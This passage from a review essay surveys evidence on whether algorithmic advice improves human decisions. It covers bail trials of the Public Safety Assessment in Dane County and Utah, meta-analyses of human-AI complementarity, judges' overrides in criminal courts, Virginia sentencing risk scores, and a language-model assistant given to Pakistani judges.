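The method also assumes that seeing advice in one case doesn't change how the judge handles another. Raji and Liu (2025) doubt this in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. The Dane County judge saw the recommendation only in even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to treat defendants consistently might ignore a score that is missing half the time, or might learn from it and apply the lesson to cases without a score. Either way, the trial would underestimate what the advice can do.

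In one of their models, a judge follows the advice only if it appears in more than a certain share of cases. If that share is 60%, a trial that shows the advice in half of the cases will find no effect, even though the tool would change decisions if the court used it in every case. In their other models, judges become less responsive to the advice after seeing too many high-risk predictions or too many mistakes.

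These models draw on psychological research. Raji and Liu used the Dane County data to simulate how a trial's design could change its result, but they did not show that the judge there behaved in any of these ways. Ben-Michael and colleagues limited their analysis to first arrests to make interference between cases less likely, and they cite earlier evidence from the trial that is consistent with there being none. But a trial with one judge can't show what that judge would do with advice in every case. A better design would involve many judges and randomly vary the share of cases in which each one sees the advice. Economists already use such two-level designs, for example to study help for job seekers.

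### Comparing people with an ideal user

A trial can show that advice reduced errors by 2 points without showing whether a 10-point reduction was possible. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare the result with two scores. The baseline is the score of the person alone or the AI alone, whichever is better. The benchmark is the score of an ideal user who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and always chooses the answer more likely to be right on that information. The difference between the benchmark and the baseline is the most that choosing between the two answers could improve the score.

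They then divide the person's shortfall into two parts. To do this they imagine another ideal user who must follow the AI as often as the real person does when the two disagree, but who picks the best cases in which to do it. Take these invented scores:

| | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Baseline (the AI alone) | 80% |
| Real person with advice | 82% |
| Ideal user who follows the AI as often as the person does | 88% |
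| Benchmark (ideal user) | 90% |

The possible gain is 10 points, and the person achieved 2 of them. They lost 2 points by following the AI too often or too seldom, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The remaining 6 points are discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. Telling this person to trust the AI more, or less, could recover 2 points at most. They mainly need help recognising when the AI is likely to be wrong.

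Guo and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed the law-school admission questions from the experiments by Bansal and colleagues. The human-AI pairs had outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, but had achieved only a small part of the possible gain. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people over-reliant. Participants did follow the AI more often than an ideal user would, but this accounted for very little of the shortfall, most of which came from following the AI in the wrong cases.

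In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the benchmark was barely higher than the AI's own score. Even an ideal user would have gained almost nothing from the participants' answers, so the experiment had little chance of finding complementarity. Its designers could have found this out by collecting people's unaided answers first.

The third reanalysis concerned predictions of rearrest. The original researchers had found no clear difference in accuracy between people who made their own prediction first and people who saw the AI's prediction immediately. Guo and colleagues found that those who predicted first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss.

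The benchmark applies only to a choice between two answers, so it doesn't suit a loan officer who can settle on an interest rate between their own and the model's. It also requires knowing the right answer for every case, which bail data don't provide. If no two cases are alike, an ideal user fitted to the experiment's results will appear to perform better than any real user could. Guo and colleagues repeated their analysis with a more cautious estimate and reached the same conclusions.

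### What participants knew

A good decision can still turn out badly. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that researchers should compare a decision with the best one available given what the person knew. An earlier version of the paper uses the example of people who see a weather forecast and decide whether to take an umbrella. Someone who takes one because rain is likely has decided well, even if the day stays dry.

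Researchers can't call a participant's decision flawed unless they gave the participant enough information to find the best one. Suppose they tell participants that an AI predicts whether flights will be late with 80% accuracy, and it predicts that a certain flight will be late. If the AI is equally accurate for late and punctual flights, the chance of a delay is 80% when half of all flights are late, but only about 17% when 5% are. A participant who doesn't know how common delays are can't tell whether to act on the warning. If they ignore it and the flight is late, the researchers may record under-reliance, but the participant may simply have guessed a lower rate of delays than the true one.

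Hullman and colleagues reviewed 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them, the task had a right answer that participants were uncertain about, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in human decisions. Only 7 of these gave participants enough information to work out the best answer in every condition, and 3 more did in some conditions. In 25 of the 39, the researchers judged answers by a different rule from the one they used to pay participants. For example, a participant paid a flat fee has no stated reason to prefer one kind of error to another.

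This criticism weakens many claims that people are biased or over-reliant, including some discussed in later sections. It weakens findings about the effect of advice less. If a randomised experiment finds that people with an AI get more answers right, the AI caused the improvement, even if nobody can say how well the participants should have done. The same is true of the bail trial, where good and bad luck affect both groups alike. But the judge in that trial may have had a different loss ratio in mind from the researchers', so a decision they count as an "error" could be what the judge intended.

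### How many cases a test needs

Advice that prevents 1 error in 10 would be valuable, but it takes a large trial to detect. Suppose people make errors in 20% of cases without advice and 18% with it. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists. With the usual 5% significance level, the number of cases needed in each group is approximately

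n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.18 × 0.82) / (0.20 − 0.18)² ≈ 6,000

The difference is squared, so detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many cases. The Dane County analysis used 1,891 cases, or about 945 per group. By this formula, a trial of that size can reliably detect only changes of about 5 points or more, such as a fall in the error rate from 20% to 15%.

Even that is optimistic for bail, because the formula assumes that researchers can see every error. When they must infer the change in false positives from the number of people released, chance variation in that number adds to the uncertainty. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate that 2,000 cases in total would give only 30% power to detect a 5-point change and 82% power to detect a 10-point change. On the same assumptions, detecting a 2-point change with 80% power would take roughly 24,000 cases per group.

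They describe their estimates as relatively precise, but the margin of error on the overall change in the error rate was about 7 percentage points in either direction. A trial like this could find "no significant effect" whether the tool was useful or harmful. It would almost certainly miss a 2-point change, which amounts to 1,000 decisions a year in a court system with 50,000 annual hearings.

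## How often does the pair beat the better of the two?

Most experiments on AI advice are too small to settle much by themselves, so researchers combine them in a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. It includes only experiments that reported scores for people alone, the AI alone and people with the AI. Many experiments tested several conditions, so there were 370 comparisons.

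In 315 of these, people made decisions and the experimenters scored them on accuracy. The pair did better than either the people or the AI alone in 140 (44%). Some of those wins were probably luck, and a simple count ignores how large the gains and losses were.

### The average result

The experiments measured performance in different units, such as the share of correct answers or the size of an error. Vaccaro and colleagues put them on one scale by converting each result to Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how much participants' scores vary:

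g = J × (average of the pair − average of the baseline) / standard deviation

J is a correction slightly below 1, used because small samples tend to exaggerate differences on this scale. If people average 70% alone and 75% with an AI, and the standard deviation is 10 points, g is about 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the same improvement would give a g of only 0.25, so an average g can't be converted into a number of errors avoided.

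| Pair compared with | Comparisons | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 370 | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where people were better alone | 121 | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
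| The better of the two, where the AI was better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People did much better with AI than without it, but on average the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The first result may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers found signs that journals favor studies in which AI helps people. They found no such signs for the second result. The second comparison is slightly biased against the pair, because the experimenters could see afterwards which of the two had scored higher. When the two are close, luck partly decides which one that is, and this raises the score the pair has to beat.

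The average of −0.23 also depends on which experiments people chose to run. The AI was better alone in two thirds of the comparisons. If it had been better in only half of them, the average would have been close to zero, judging by the last two rows. So a hospital would learn more about what to expect from its own system by finding out whether the AI or its doctors are better alone.

Even then, the result could differ greatly from the average. Chance accounts for only about 2% of the variation among the 370 results. After allowing for chance, the standard deviation of the effects is about 1.1, nearly five times the average loss. If the effects follow a normal distribution, about 42% of them are positive, which is close to the share found by simply counting the positive results.

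Some of this variation is related to the type of task. The average was −0.53 for yes-or-no answers and −0.81 for numerical ones, but +0.11 when people chose among several categories. This is a bad sign for bail decisions, which are often yes-or-no, and for interest rates, which are numerical. But the tasks also differed in other ways, including how good people were at them, so the format of the answer may not be the cause.

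Two popular design features, explaining the AI's output and showing its confidence, made no significant difference. The average was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without them. It was −0.12 when participants saw the AI's confidence and −0.29 when they didn't. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should spend less effort on these features and more on how to divide the task between the human and the AI.

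### Does the better judge also use advice better?

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to trust it. Thomas Malone, one of the three researchers, gave the same explanation in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*.

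Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong tested people on hotel reviews and birds, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in both tasks. With the AI, people's accuracy rose from 55% to 69% on the reviews and from 81% to 90% on the birds.

The scores alone allow a rough test of the idea. Suppose people always ended up with either their own first answer or the AI's, and their errors were independent of the AI's. On the reviews, exactly one of the two answers would have been right in about 48% of cases, and people must have picked the right one in about 60% of those. They would have done better by always picking the AI's answer, which was right in 69% of those cases. On the birds, exactly one answer would have been right in about 36% of cases, and people must have picked it in about 86% of those.

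The errors may not have been independent, but however much they overlapped, people picked correctly in at most 78% of these cases for the reviews and at least 78% for the birds. So they used the advice better on the task they were better at.

That doesn't show why. They may have had a better sense of their own ability with birds, as the hypothesis implies, or the AI's mistakes about birds may have been easier to see. This is also only one pair of tasks. Across the whole meta-analysis, some of the difference between +0.46 and −0.54 must arise because the same habits of overriding the AI reduce performance more when the AI is better.

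### Learning whether the advice was right

People can hardly learn when to trust an AI if nobody tells them when it was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only 10 included conditions with outcome feedback, meaning that participants learned the right answer after deciding. The typical participant made 30 decisions in a single session, with no practice or feedback.

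Berger and colleagues then compared the pair with the better of the two again, separating the results by feedback:

| Condition | Comparisons | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

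They think explanations help mainly when people can check them against results. A radiologist who sees the biopsy reports, for example, might notice that the AI is usually wrong when it points to the edge of a rib. Without the reports, the explanations may all sound equally convincing.

The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Three of the four intervals include or touch zero, and the interval for the difference between the last two rows runs from 0 to 0.94. None of the experiments varied feedback at random, so those that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways that affected the results.

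According to Berger and colleagues' list, only four of the ten papers with feedback also tested explanations. One of the four is *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* by Bansal and colleagues, who matched the AI's accuracy to the average participant's, which makes complementarity easier to achieve. Their human-AI pairs achieved it even without explanations. When Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis with each of the original meta-analysis's other variables added in turn, the effects kept the same direction. But with only four papers, statistical adjustment can't do much to account for other differences between the studies.

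Berger and colleagues found more direct evidence of learning in three studies that had published every decision. Participants gradually came to rely more on an AI that was better than they were, provided they had informative signals to learn from. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly. Like Hullman and colleagues, they worry that participants often lacked the information they needed to decide well.

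Even if feedback works, many professionals can't get it. A lender may wait months to learn whether a borrower will repay, and can't learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Judges likewise can't learn what a detained defendant would have done if released. This is known as the selective labels problem.

### Newer AI

The 2024 meta-analysis covers papers only up to mid-2023, so it includes very little on modern language models. Many of the systems were simple statistical models. Pairs using these did worse, averaging −0.59 against the better of the two, compared with −0.02 for pairs using deep learning. The overall average rose from −0.56 for papers from 2020 to +0.11 for papers from 2023, though the true 2023 figure could easily be zero.

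Generative AI hasn't changed this so far. *AutoAnalysis*, a 2026 meta-analysis of generative AI by Vaccaro and colleagues, used almost entirely different experiments and got a similar result. The pair's average effect was +0.53 against people alone and −0.35 against the better of the two, with an interval of −0.52 to −0.18. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the 8 most unusual ones, but it remains clearly negative.

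AI agents did nearly all the work for *AutoAnalysis*, including finding the papers and extracting the numbers. A model from a different company rechecked the numbers from 30 papers and found no errors. Its decisions about which papers to include matched the original ones 83% of the time, and the mismatches involved papers it couldn't open. The researchers' own checks were also small. A greater limitation is that few experiments tested the AI alone, and those that did may have used unusual tasks.

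Dividing the work looks more promising in both meta-analyses. In *AutoAnalysis*, pairs did better relative to the stronger of the two when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The 2024 meta-analysis included only three such experiments. In one, the AI classified an image itself if its confidence was higher than its estimate of the person's, and otherwise passed the image to the person. Together they classified 84% of images correctly, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In another, people edited summaries that an AI had drafted, and the edited summaries were worse than those people wrote alone.

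Conversation may also help a pair beat its better member. Riedl and Weidmann analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. Working alone, people got 55.5% right, GPT-4o got 71% and Llama-3.1-8B got 39%. People gained about 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama, so both pairs beat their better member. People improved even on questions that the model couldn't answer by itself.

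Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, in which participants saw the AI's advice but couldn't reply. The pairs did worse than unaided people on every question the AI got wrong. Overall, they still beat both unaided people and the AI alone, but Riedl and Weidmann found that for the law-school questions this result didn't generalise beyond the questions used.

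This is some of the best evidence that a pair can gain by doing more than choosing between two answers. But the two sets of experiments used different tasks and different AI systems, so conversation may not explain the difference in results. Both language models are also old, and current ones are much stronger at maths and physics, which leaves people less to add.

### Professionals

Many participants in these experiments were crowdworkers or students, but the 2024 meta-analysis found the same average for experts and non-experts, −0.23 relative to the better of the two. The interval for experts ran from −0.51 to 0.04, so their true average could be a substantial loss or no loss.

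The evidence on professionals with language models is thinner still. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for studies up to June 2025 and found ten that qualified. Only two could be combined to estimate diagnostic accuracy. Clinicians with a model were 1.59 times as likely to be right as clinicians alone, but the interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, too wide to show whether the model helped or hurt. Two studies also gave combined scores for diagnosis and treatment. On these, the model added about 5 percentage points, but the predicted effect in a new study ranged from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians with the model did not always beat it.

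In 2025, Peng Liu and colleagues analysed 52 clinical studies of medical AI. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, they found that AI usually improved clinicians' performance, but that the pair outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

Experts may also work differently in an experiment than they do in their jobs. Berger and colleagues found that all 370 comparisons in the 2024 meta-analysis came from laboratory or online settings, and none from a field experiment. A radiologist in such a study may read 30 scans for a researcher, with no patient waiting and no colleague to ask. Evidence about judges, loan officers and doctors at work has to come from courts, lenders and hospitals.

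## What has algorithmic advice done to decisions in criminal courts?

Dozens of American court systems give judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Researchers can therefore study its effect on real cases, and two randomised trials have tested it. The PSA scores the risks of a missed court date and a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and adds a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a violent offence. Its nine inputs don't include race or sex. Local rules turn the scores into a recommendation, so two people with identical scores can get different recommendations in different counties.

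### One judge in Dane County

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* analyses interim data from the Dane County bail trial, in which the judge saw the PSA's recommendation in a random half of cases. It covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial.

The judge went against the recommendation in just over 30% of cases, usually to be more lenient. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, but did not significantly change the overall error rate, unnecessary bail or releases followed by a new arrest. The same was true for men, women, white defendants and non-white defendants separately.

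Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if decisions had followed the PSA alone. There would have been substantially more unnecessary bail than under the judge, with no clear difference in releases followed by a new arrest. The data favored the unaided judge if an unnecessary bail decision was at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. Below that ratio the data were inconclusive, and they did not favor the PSA at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

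The researchers then gave the PSA's inputs to the language model Llama 3 and asked it to choose between bail and release. It was also harsher than the judge and recommended substantially more unnecessary bail in every group. But Llama 3 is far behind current models and didn't see the rest of the case file, so this is weak evidence about what a language model could do today.

Advice that doesn't help on average could still help in some cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for a rule that uses the three PSA scores to decide when to show the judge the recommendation. The best one they found shows it only when the violence flag is on and the other two scores are relatively high, so for the great majority of defendants the judge would do better not to see it. A similar rule describes when the judge should simply follow the recommendation. But they estimated that selective advice would lower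 the error rate by only about 1 percentage point, and the trial was too small to measure a change of that size reliably.

### When bail makes little difference

The trial enrolled cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and researchers followed the defendants for two more years. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, summarise the final results. The commissioners, as Dane County calls the officials who hold these hearings, moved modestly towards the recommendations. The change was clear among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest:

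| Decision | PSA not shown | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond (no deposit) | 58% | 45% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 19% | 30% |
| Higher cash bail | 23% | 25% |

These changes had no measurable effect on what happened to defendants. Across the trial, 28% of people were arrested again when the commissioner had the PSA and 27% when the commissioner didn't. Violent arrests, missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended and measures of racial fairness didn't differ significantly either.

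Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guesses. One is that the PSA didn't predict risk well in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. The other is that bail rarely changes what people do. They estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would misbehave after one bail decision and not after another.

If that is right, even large changes in bail decisions would have little effect on crime. Among people who scored 5, the PSA moved about 13 in every 100 from a signature bond to cash bail. If bail changes the behavior of 1 in 20 of those moved, the move would prevent less than one new arrest per 100 people. More accurate advice could still spare people bail they don't need, which is worth doing even if it prevents no crime.

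### The same formula in Utah

A larger trial of the PSA, in four Utah counties, had different results. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 first arrests from the trial. The Utah judges decided on pretrial release from files, without a hearing. They read the charges and the arresting officer's sworn statement, and could look up the defendant's criminal record. They also saw the PSA if the trial had assigned the defendant to the PSA group.

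In Dane County the PSA was harsher than the judge, but in Utah it was much more lenient. When it recommended release, judges who hadn't seen the recommendation still required cash bail about 80% of the time. Judges who had seen it did so about 72% of the time. Adding up the paper's breakdown of cases gives these approximate totals:

| | PSA not shown | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge released the person without cash bail | 18% | 24% |
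| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 42% | 48% |
| Person was arrested again within two years | 16% | 17% |

The PSA made judges more lenient, since the increase in releases is too large to be chance. It led to at most a small increase in crime, and the difference in new arrests could easily be chance. Both states calculate the scores with the same formula, so the reversal must be due to local rules, judges or defendants.

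Whether the Utah decisions were better is harder to say. The Dane County analysis counted bail as correct for anyone who would be arrested again if released without it. Imai and colleagues also consider what the person would do after bail, which gives four types of defendant:

- **Safe:** no new arrest under either decision.
- **Preventable:** a new arrest only after release without bail.
- **Hopeless:** a new arrest under either decision.
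- **Backlash:** a new arrest only after bail.

Bail prevents a new arrest only for people of the preventable type. Nobody can observe the same person's outcome both with and without bail, so the researchers compare people with similar files who got different decisions. This comparison is valid only if the files contain everything relevant that the judges knew, an assumption that is more believable in Utah than in a courtroom.

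The researchers then varied how much weight they gave to a new arrest, to bail itself and to regret over a decision that proved unnecessary. The more weight they gave to bail, the wider the range of other assumptions under which the results favored judges who had the PSA. Someone who thinks cash bail does little harm could read the same trial differently.

### The few judges who beat the algorithm

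Neither trial shows whether some judges are better than others at overriding the algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines this question in a large mid-Atlantic city that was one of the first in the country to use a pretrial risk tool. It compares each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants.

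Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants. The algorithm would instead release the 80 with the lowest risk scores. If more of the judge's 80 miss court or get arrested than of the algorithm's 80, the judge's overrides have made the decisions less accurate.

The judge will have detained some of the 80 defendants the algorithm would have released, so nobody knows how they would have behaved. But the city assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate this from the defendants whom more lenient judges released. Suppose one judge releases 80% of low-scoring defendants, and 10% of those released commit misconduct. Another releases 90%, and 12% of them do. Extending that trend to a judge who releases all low-scoring defendants gives 14%, which is the estimated misconduct rate for the algorithm.

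On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The 10% who did better than the algorithm also made fairer decisions. Complementarity also requires that they did better than they would have without the tool, which is unknown because all the judges had it.

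The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups also had similar politics, demographics and experience, though the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Angelova and colleagues think the better judges did better because of how they used information that the algorithm lacked.

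The weaker judges gave too much weight to factors like an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating factors, which predict more. They were also more easily swayed by unrelated cases. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they detained more low-risk defendants without detectably reducing misconduct. The better judges used cash bail less often and conditions such as drug treatment or counselling more often. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race.

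These results are suggestive at best. According to Dyevre and Ahmad Shahvaroughi, the study covered only 62 judges, so the better group would have contained about six people.

### Why the results differ from Dane County's

The Dane County judge made fewer unnecessary bail decisions than the algorithm would have, but most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm they were compared with. The main reason for the difference may be how the researchers treated the release rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA recommendations that the county's rules produced. Following them would have meant setting bail more often, and therefore more unnecessary bail, even if the scores ranked people fairly well. Angelova and colleagues tested how well their algorithm ranked defendants by having it release as many people as the judge did.

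The tools may also have differed in quality, since the PSA's scores did a poor job of separating higher-risk from lower-risk people in Dane County. If one judge in ten can beat an algorithm, the single judge in the Dane County analysis may have been one of them. The kind of misconduct measured probably matters less, since Angelova and colleagues counted missed court dates as well as new arrests but got similar results for new arrests alone.

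The two studies can both be right about whether advice helps judges, because a judge can improve with an algorithm's help and still do worse than the algorithm. Green and Chen found this pattern in the laboratory.

If most overrides are mistakes, judges could improve by following the advice more often. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, found that judges vary greatly in how often they do. When the tool recommended release, 15% of judges followed the recommendation less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed it more than 70% of the time.

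Judges who most often followed the tool released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed it least. Yet the defendants assigned to the two groups of judges reoffended at the same rate, and racial gaps in detention were smaller among judges who followed the tool more. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the judges who were more reluctant to follow it could release more people without harming public safety.

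That conclusion goes further than the comparison supports. Judges who often follow the tool may differ in other ways, such as the conditions they attach to release, and half of the variation in how often judges follow it remains unexplained. Making reluctant judges follow every release recommendation would also prevent any overrides that were right. The mid-Atlantic results suggest that this would improve most judges' decisions overall but worsen those of a few.

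### Recommendations can shift the blame

A judge may follow a recommendation without believing it is more accurate than their own judgment. If a judge releases someone who then commits a serious crime, an official recommendation may make the decision easier to defend.

Kentucky provides a good test of algorithmic recommendations because the state introduced them without changing how it calculated risk. Judges already had access to each defendant's risk level when, in June 2011, the state began recommending no cash bail for people at low or moderate risk. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared these cases with high-risk ones, which carried no such recommendation, before and after the change.

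Decisions not to set cash bail rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The new policy also required judges to consider the risk levels, so some of the rise could have come from judges who had previously ignored them. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, she attributes a rise of 30% to 40% to the recommendations themselves, for cases near the line between moderate and high risk.

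She also found that lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced minor charges and had no risk factors, even though a judge hardly needs an algorithm to see that such people are low-risk.

This is strong evidence that a recommendation can change judges' decisions without providing new information, but weaker evidence that it did so because it shielded them from blame. Judges may instead have taken the recommendation as a sign of what the state wanted. Albright says only that her results are consistent with a reduction in judges' liability. The rise in leniency also does not show that the decisions got better. That depends on how the people treated more leniently behaved after release and how much harm bail would have done them.

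*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) cites Albright's earlier paper on Kentucky, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), as a source of concern about racial disparities. The 2025 paper's main findings are about leniency and blame, so its estimate of 30% to 40% shouldn't be read as a finding about race. Even when defendants receive the same recommendation, a racial gap can widen if judges override it more often for one group, and there is evidence of this from Virginia.

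### Sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges risk scores at sentencing for certain crimes. The scores for nonviolent offenders were meant to keep low-risk people out of jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac compared people who scored just below the cut-off for a lenient recommendation with people who scored just above it. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

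So judges did pay attention to the scores, although they gave an alternative punishment to fewer than half of the people recommended for one. Sentences fell for people with low scores but rose for people with high scores, and total incarceration for nonviolent offenders stayed the same. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the scores had helped judges to imprison the right people. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

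Researchers had expected algorithmic advice to do much more. A 2018 simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues suggested that using an algorithm for pretrial detention could cut crime by up to 24% without detaining more people. Stevenson and Doleac think such studies may have mistaken judges' pursuit of other goals for prediction errors. For example, young defendants get higher risk scores because young people reoffend more, but judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less culpable.

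The researchers simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation. The table gives the change for defendants under 23, compared with older ones:

| | Actual effect of the scores | If judges had always followed them |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | +4 percentage points | +15 percentage points |
| Sentence length | +12% | +53% |

Many of the judges' overrides for young people were mistakes if the goal was to prevent crime, but they may have been right if the goal was to give people the punishment they deserve. Researchers testing joint decision quality would have to decide how much each goal counts before they could tell whether the scores helped.

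According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, another simulation in the published 2024 version of the paper suggests that always following the recommendations for alternative punishment would have shortened sentences and reduced incarceration, but slightly increased reoffending. That is close to what Virginia's legislature wanted. But the simulation assumes that people the judges locked up would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges had good reasons for locking up some of them, the simulation underestimates the increase in reoffending.

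Virginia also scored sex offenders, and the results fit Albright's explanation. The state designed that tool to allow longer sentences for high-risk offenders, yet sentences fell on average. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they face worse consequences for wrongly releasing someone than for wrongly imprisoning someone. A low score may have protected them from political blame for being lenient.

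### Did following the advice reduce reoffending?

A more recent study of more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia seems much more favorable to the advice. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports that the recommendations made low-risk offenders more likely to avoid incarceration, by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. Defendants with such a recommendation also got jail terms almost a month shorter on average.

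These results are compatible with those of Stevenson and Doleac, who also found that low scores led to lighter sentences. But their study included people with high scores, whose heavier sentences cancelled out the reduction.

The two studies' findings on reoffending conflict. When the tool recommended an alternative punishment, about 14% of offenders reoffended if the judge agreed, compared with nearly 26% if the judge chose incarceration anyway. Yi-Jen Ho, the lead researcher, concludes from this that following the advice reduces reoffending.

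The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because judges didn't choose at random whom to incarcerate. They may have noticed something worrying that the score missed, and the higher rate would then suggest they had good reason to override the tool. Or jail itself may have made people more likely to reoffend. Stevenson and Doleac tested this by comparing people just above and just below the cut-off, who should be nearly identical. They found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing.

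Ho found that judges refused the tool's recommendations of alternative punishment more often for Black defendants. Compared with similar white offenders, Black offenders were 6% less likely to receive an alternative, and their jail terms were about a month longer on average. The recommendations did reduce the difference in how judges treated men and women.

Stevenson and Doleac found no statewide change in racial disparities, although they couldn't rule out a moderate increase. In the courts where the scores had most influence, the gap between Black and white defendants grew. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more lenient towards white defendants than Black defendants with the same high scores. RAND found smaller racial gaps among judges who followed the advice more often, so the effect of stricter adherence may depend on whether unequal scores or unequal overrides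 contribute more to the gap.

### Modest effects and frequent overrides

In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They cite an earlier meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, in which use of the tools was associated with 37% lower odds of incarceration and 15% lower odds of reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

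One limit is the tools' accuracy. Another review found that six pretrial tools, including the PSA, had an AUC, a common measure of accuracy, of 0.64 to 0.73. This means that if you pick one person who went on to misbehave and one who didn't, there is a 64% to 73% chance that the tool gave the higher risk score to the person who misbehaved, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Such a score contains useful information, but a judge who has read the file may already know much of it.

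Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also find no sign that judges rely on the tools too much. They cite the high rate of overrides and the scores' fading influence in Virginia. This is good evidence that judges don't simply approve whatever the software recommends, but it doesn't show that they follow the right recommendations. A judge who overrides 30% of recommendations could still be accepting many bad ones, and Albright's results suggest that judges sometimes accept a recommendation because doing so is safer for them.

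The reviewers describe the Dane County trial as reasonably powered, which seems generous because it could easily miss a change of 2 or 3 points in the error rate. Its result makes a large benefit or harm unlikely, but a court might well care about a smaller one.

### A language model for Pakistani judges

All these tools predict what a defendant will do. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) tested a very different kind of help on many more judges. It randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. The first got JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and court rulings, and training in how to use it. The second got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course.

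Judges mainly used the assistant to clarify legal concepts and help with drafting. Judges given the specific training used it about four times as much as those given the general course. They also used it more for tasks such as improving a text, and asked fewer open-ended legal questions, where a wrong answer is harder to spot.

Districts with more of these trained judges resolved more cases. A district with a typical share of them resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, a gain of 6.3%. Judges didn't report working longer hours.

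The trial measured the quality of decisions only indirectly. Appeals fell slightly, and a language model that the researchers had checked against experts rated the judges' writing slightly higher. The readability and length of judgments showed little sign of a decline in quality. Mehmood and colleagues also found little change in gender or religious bias in the judges' language.

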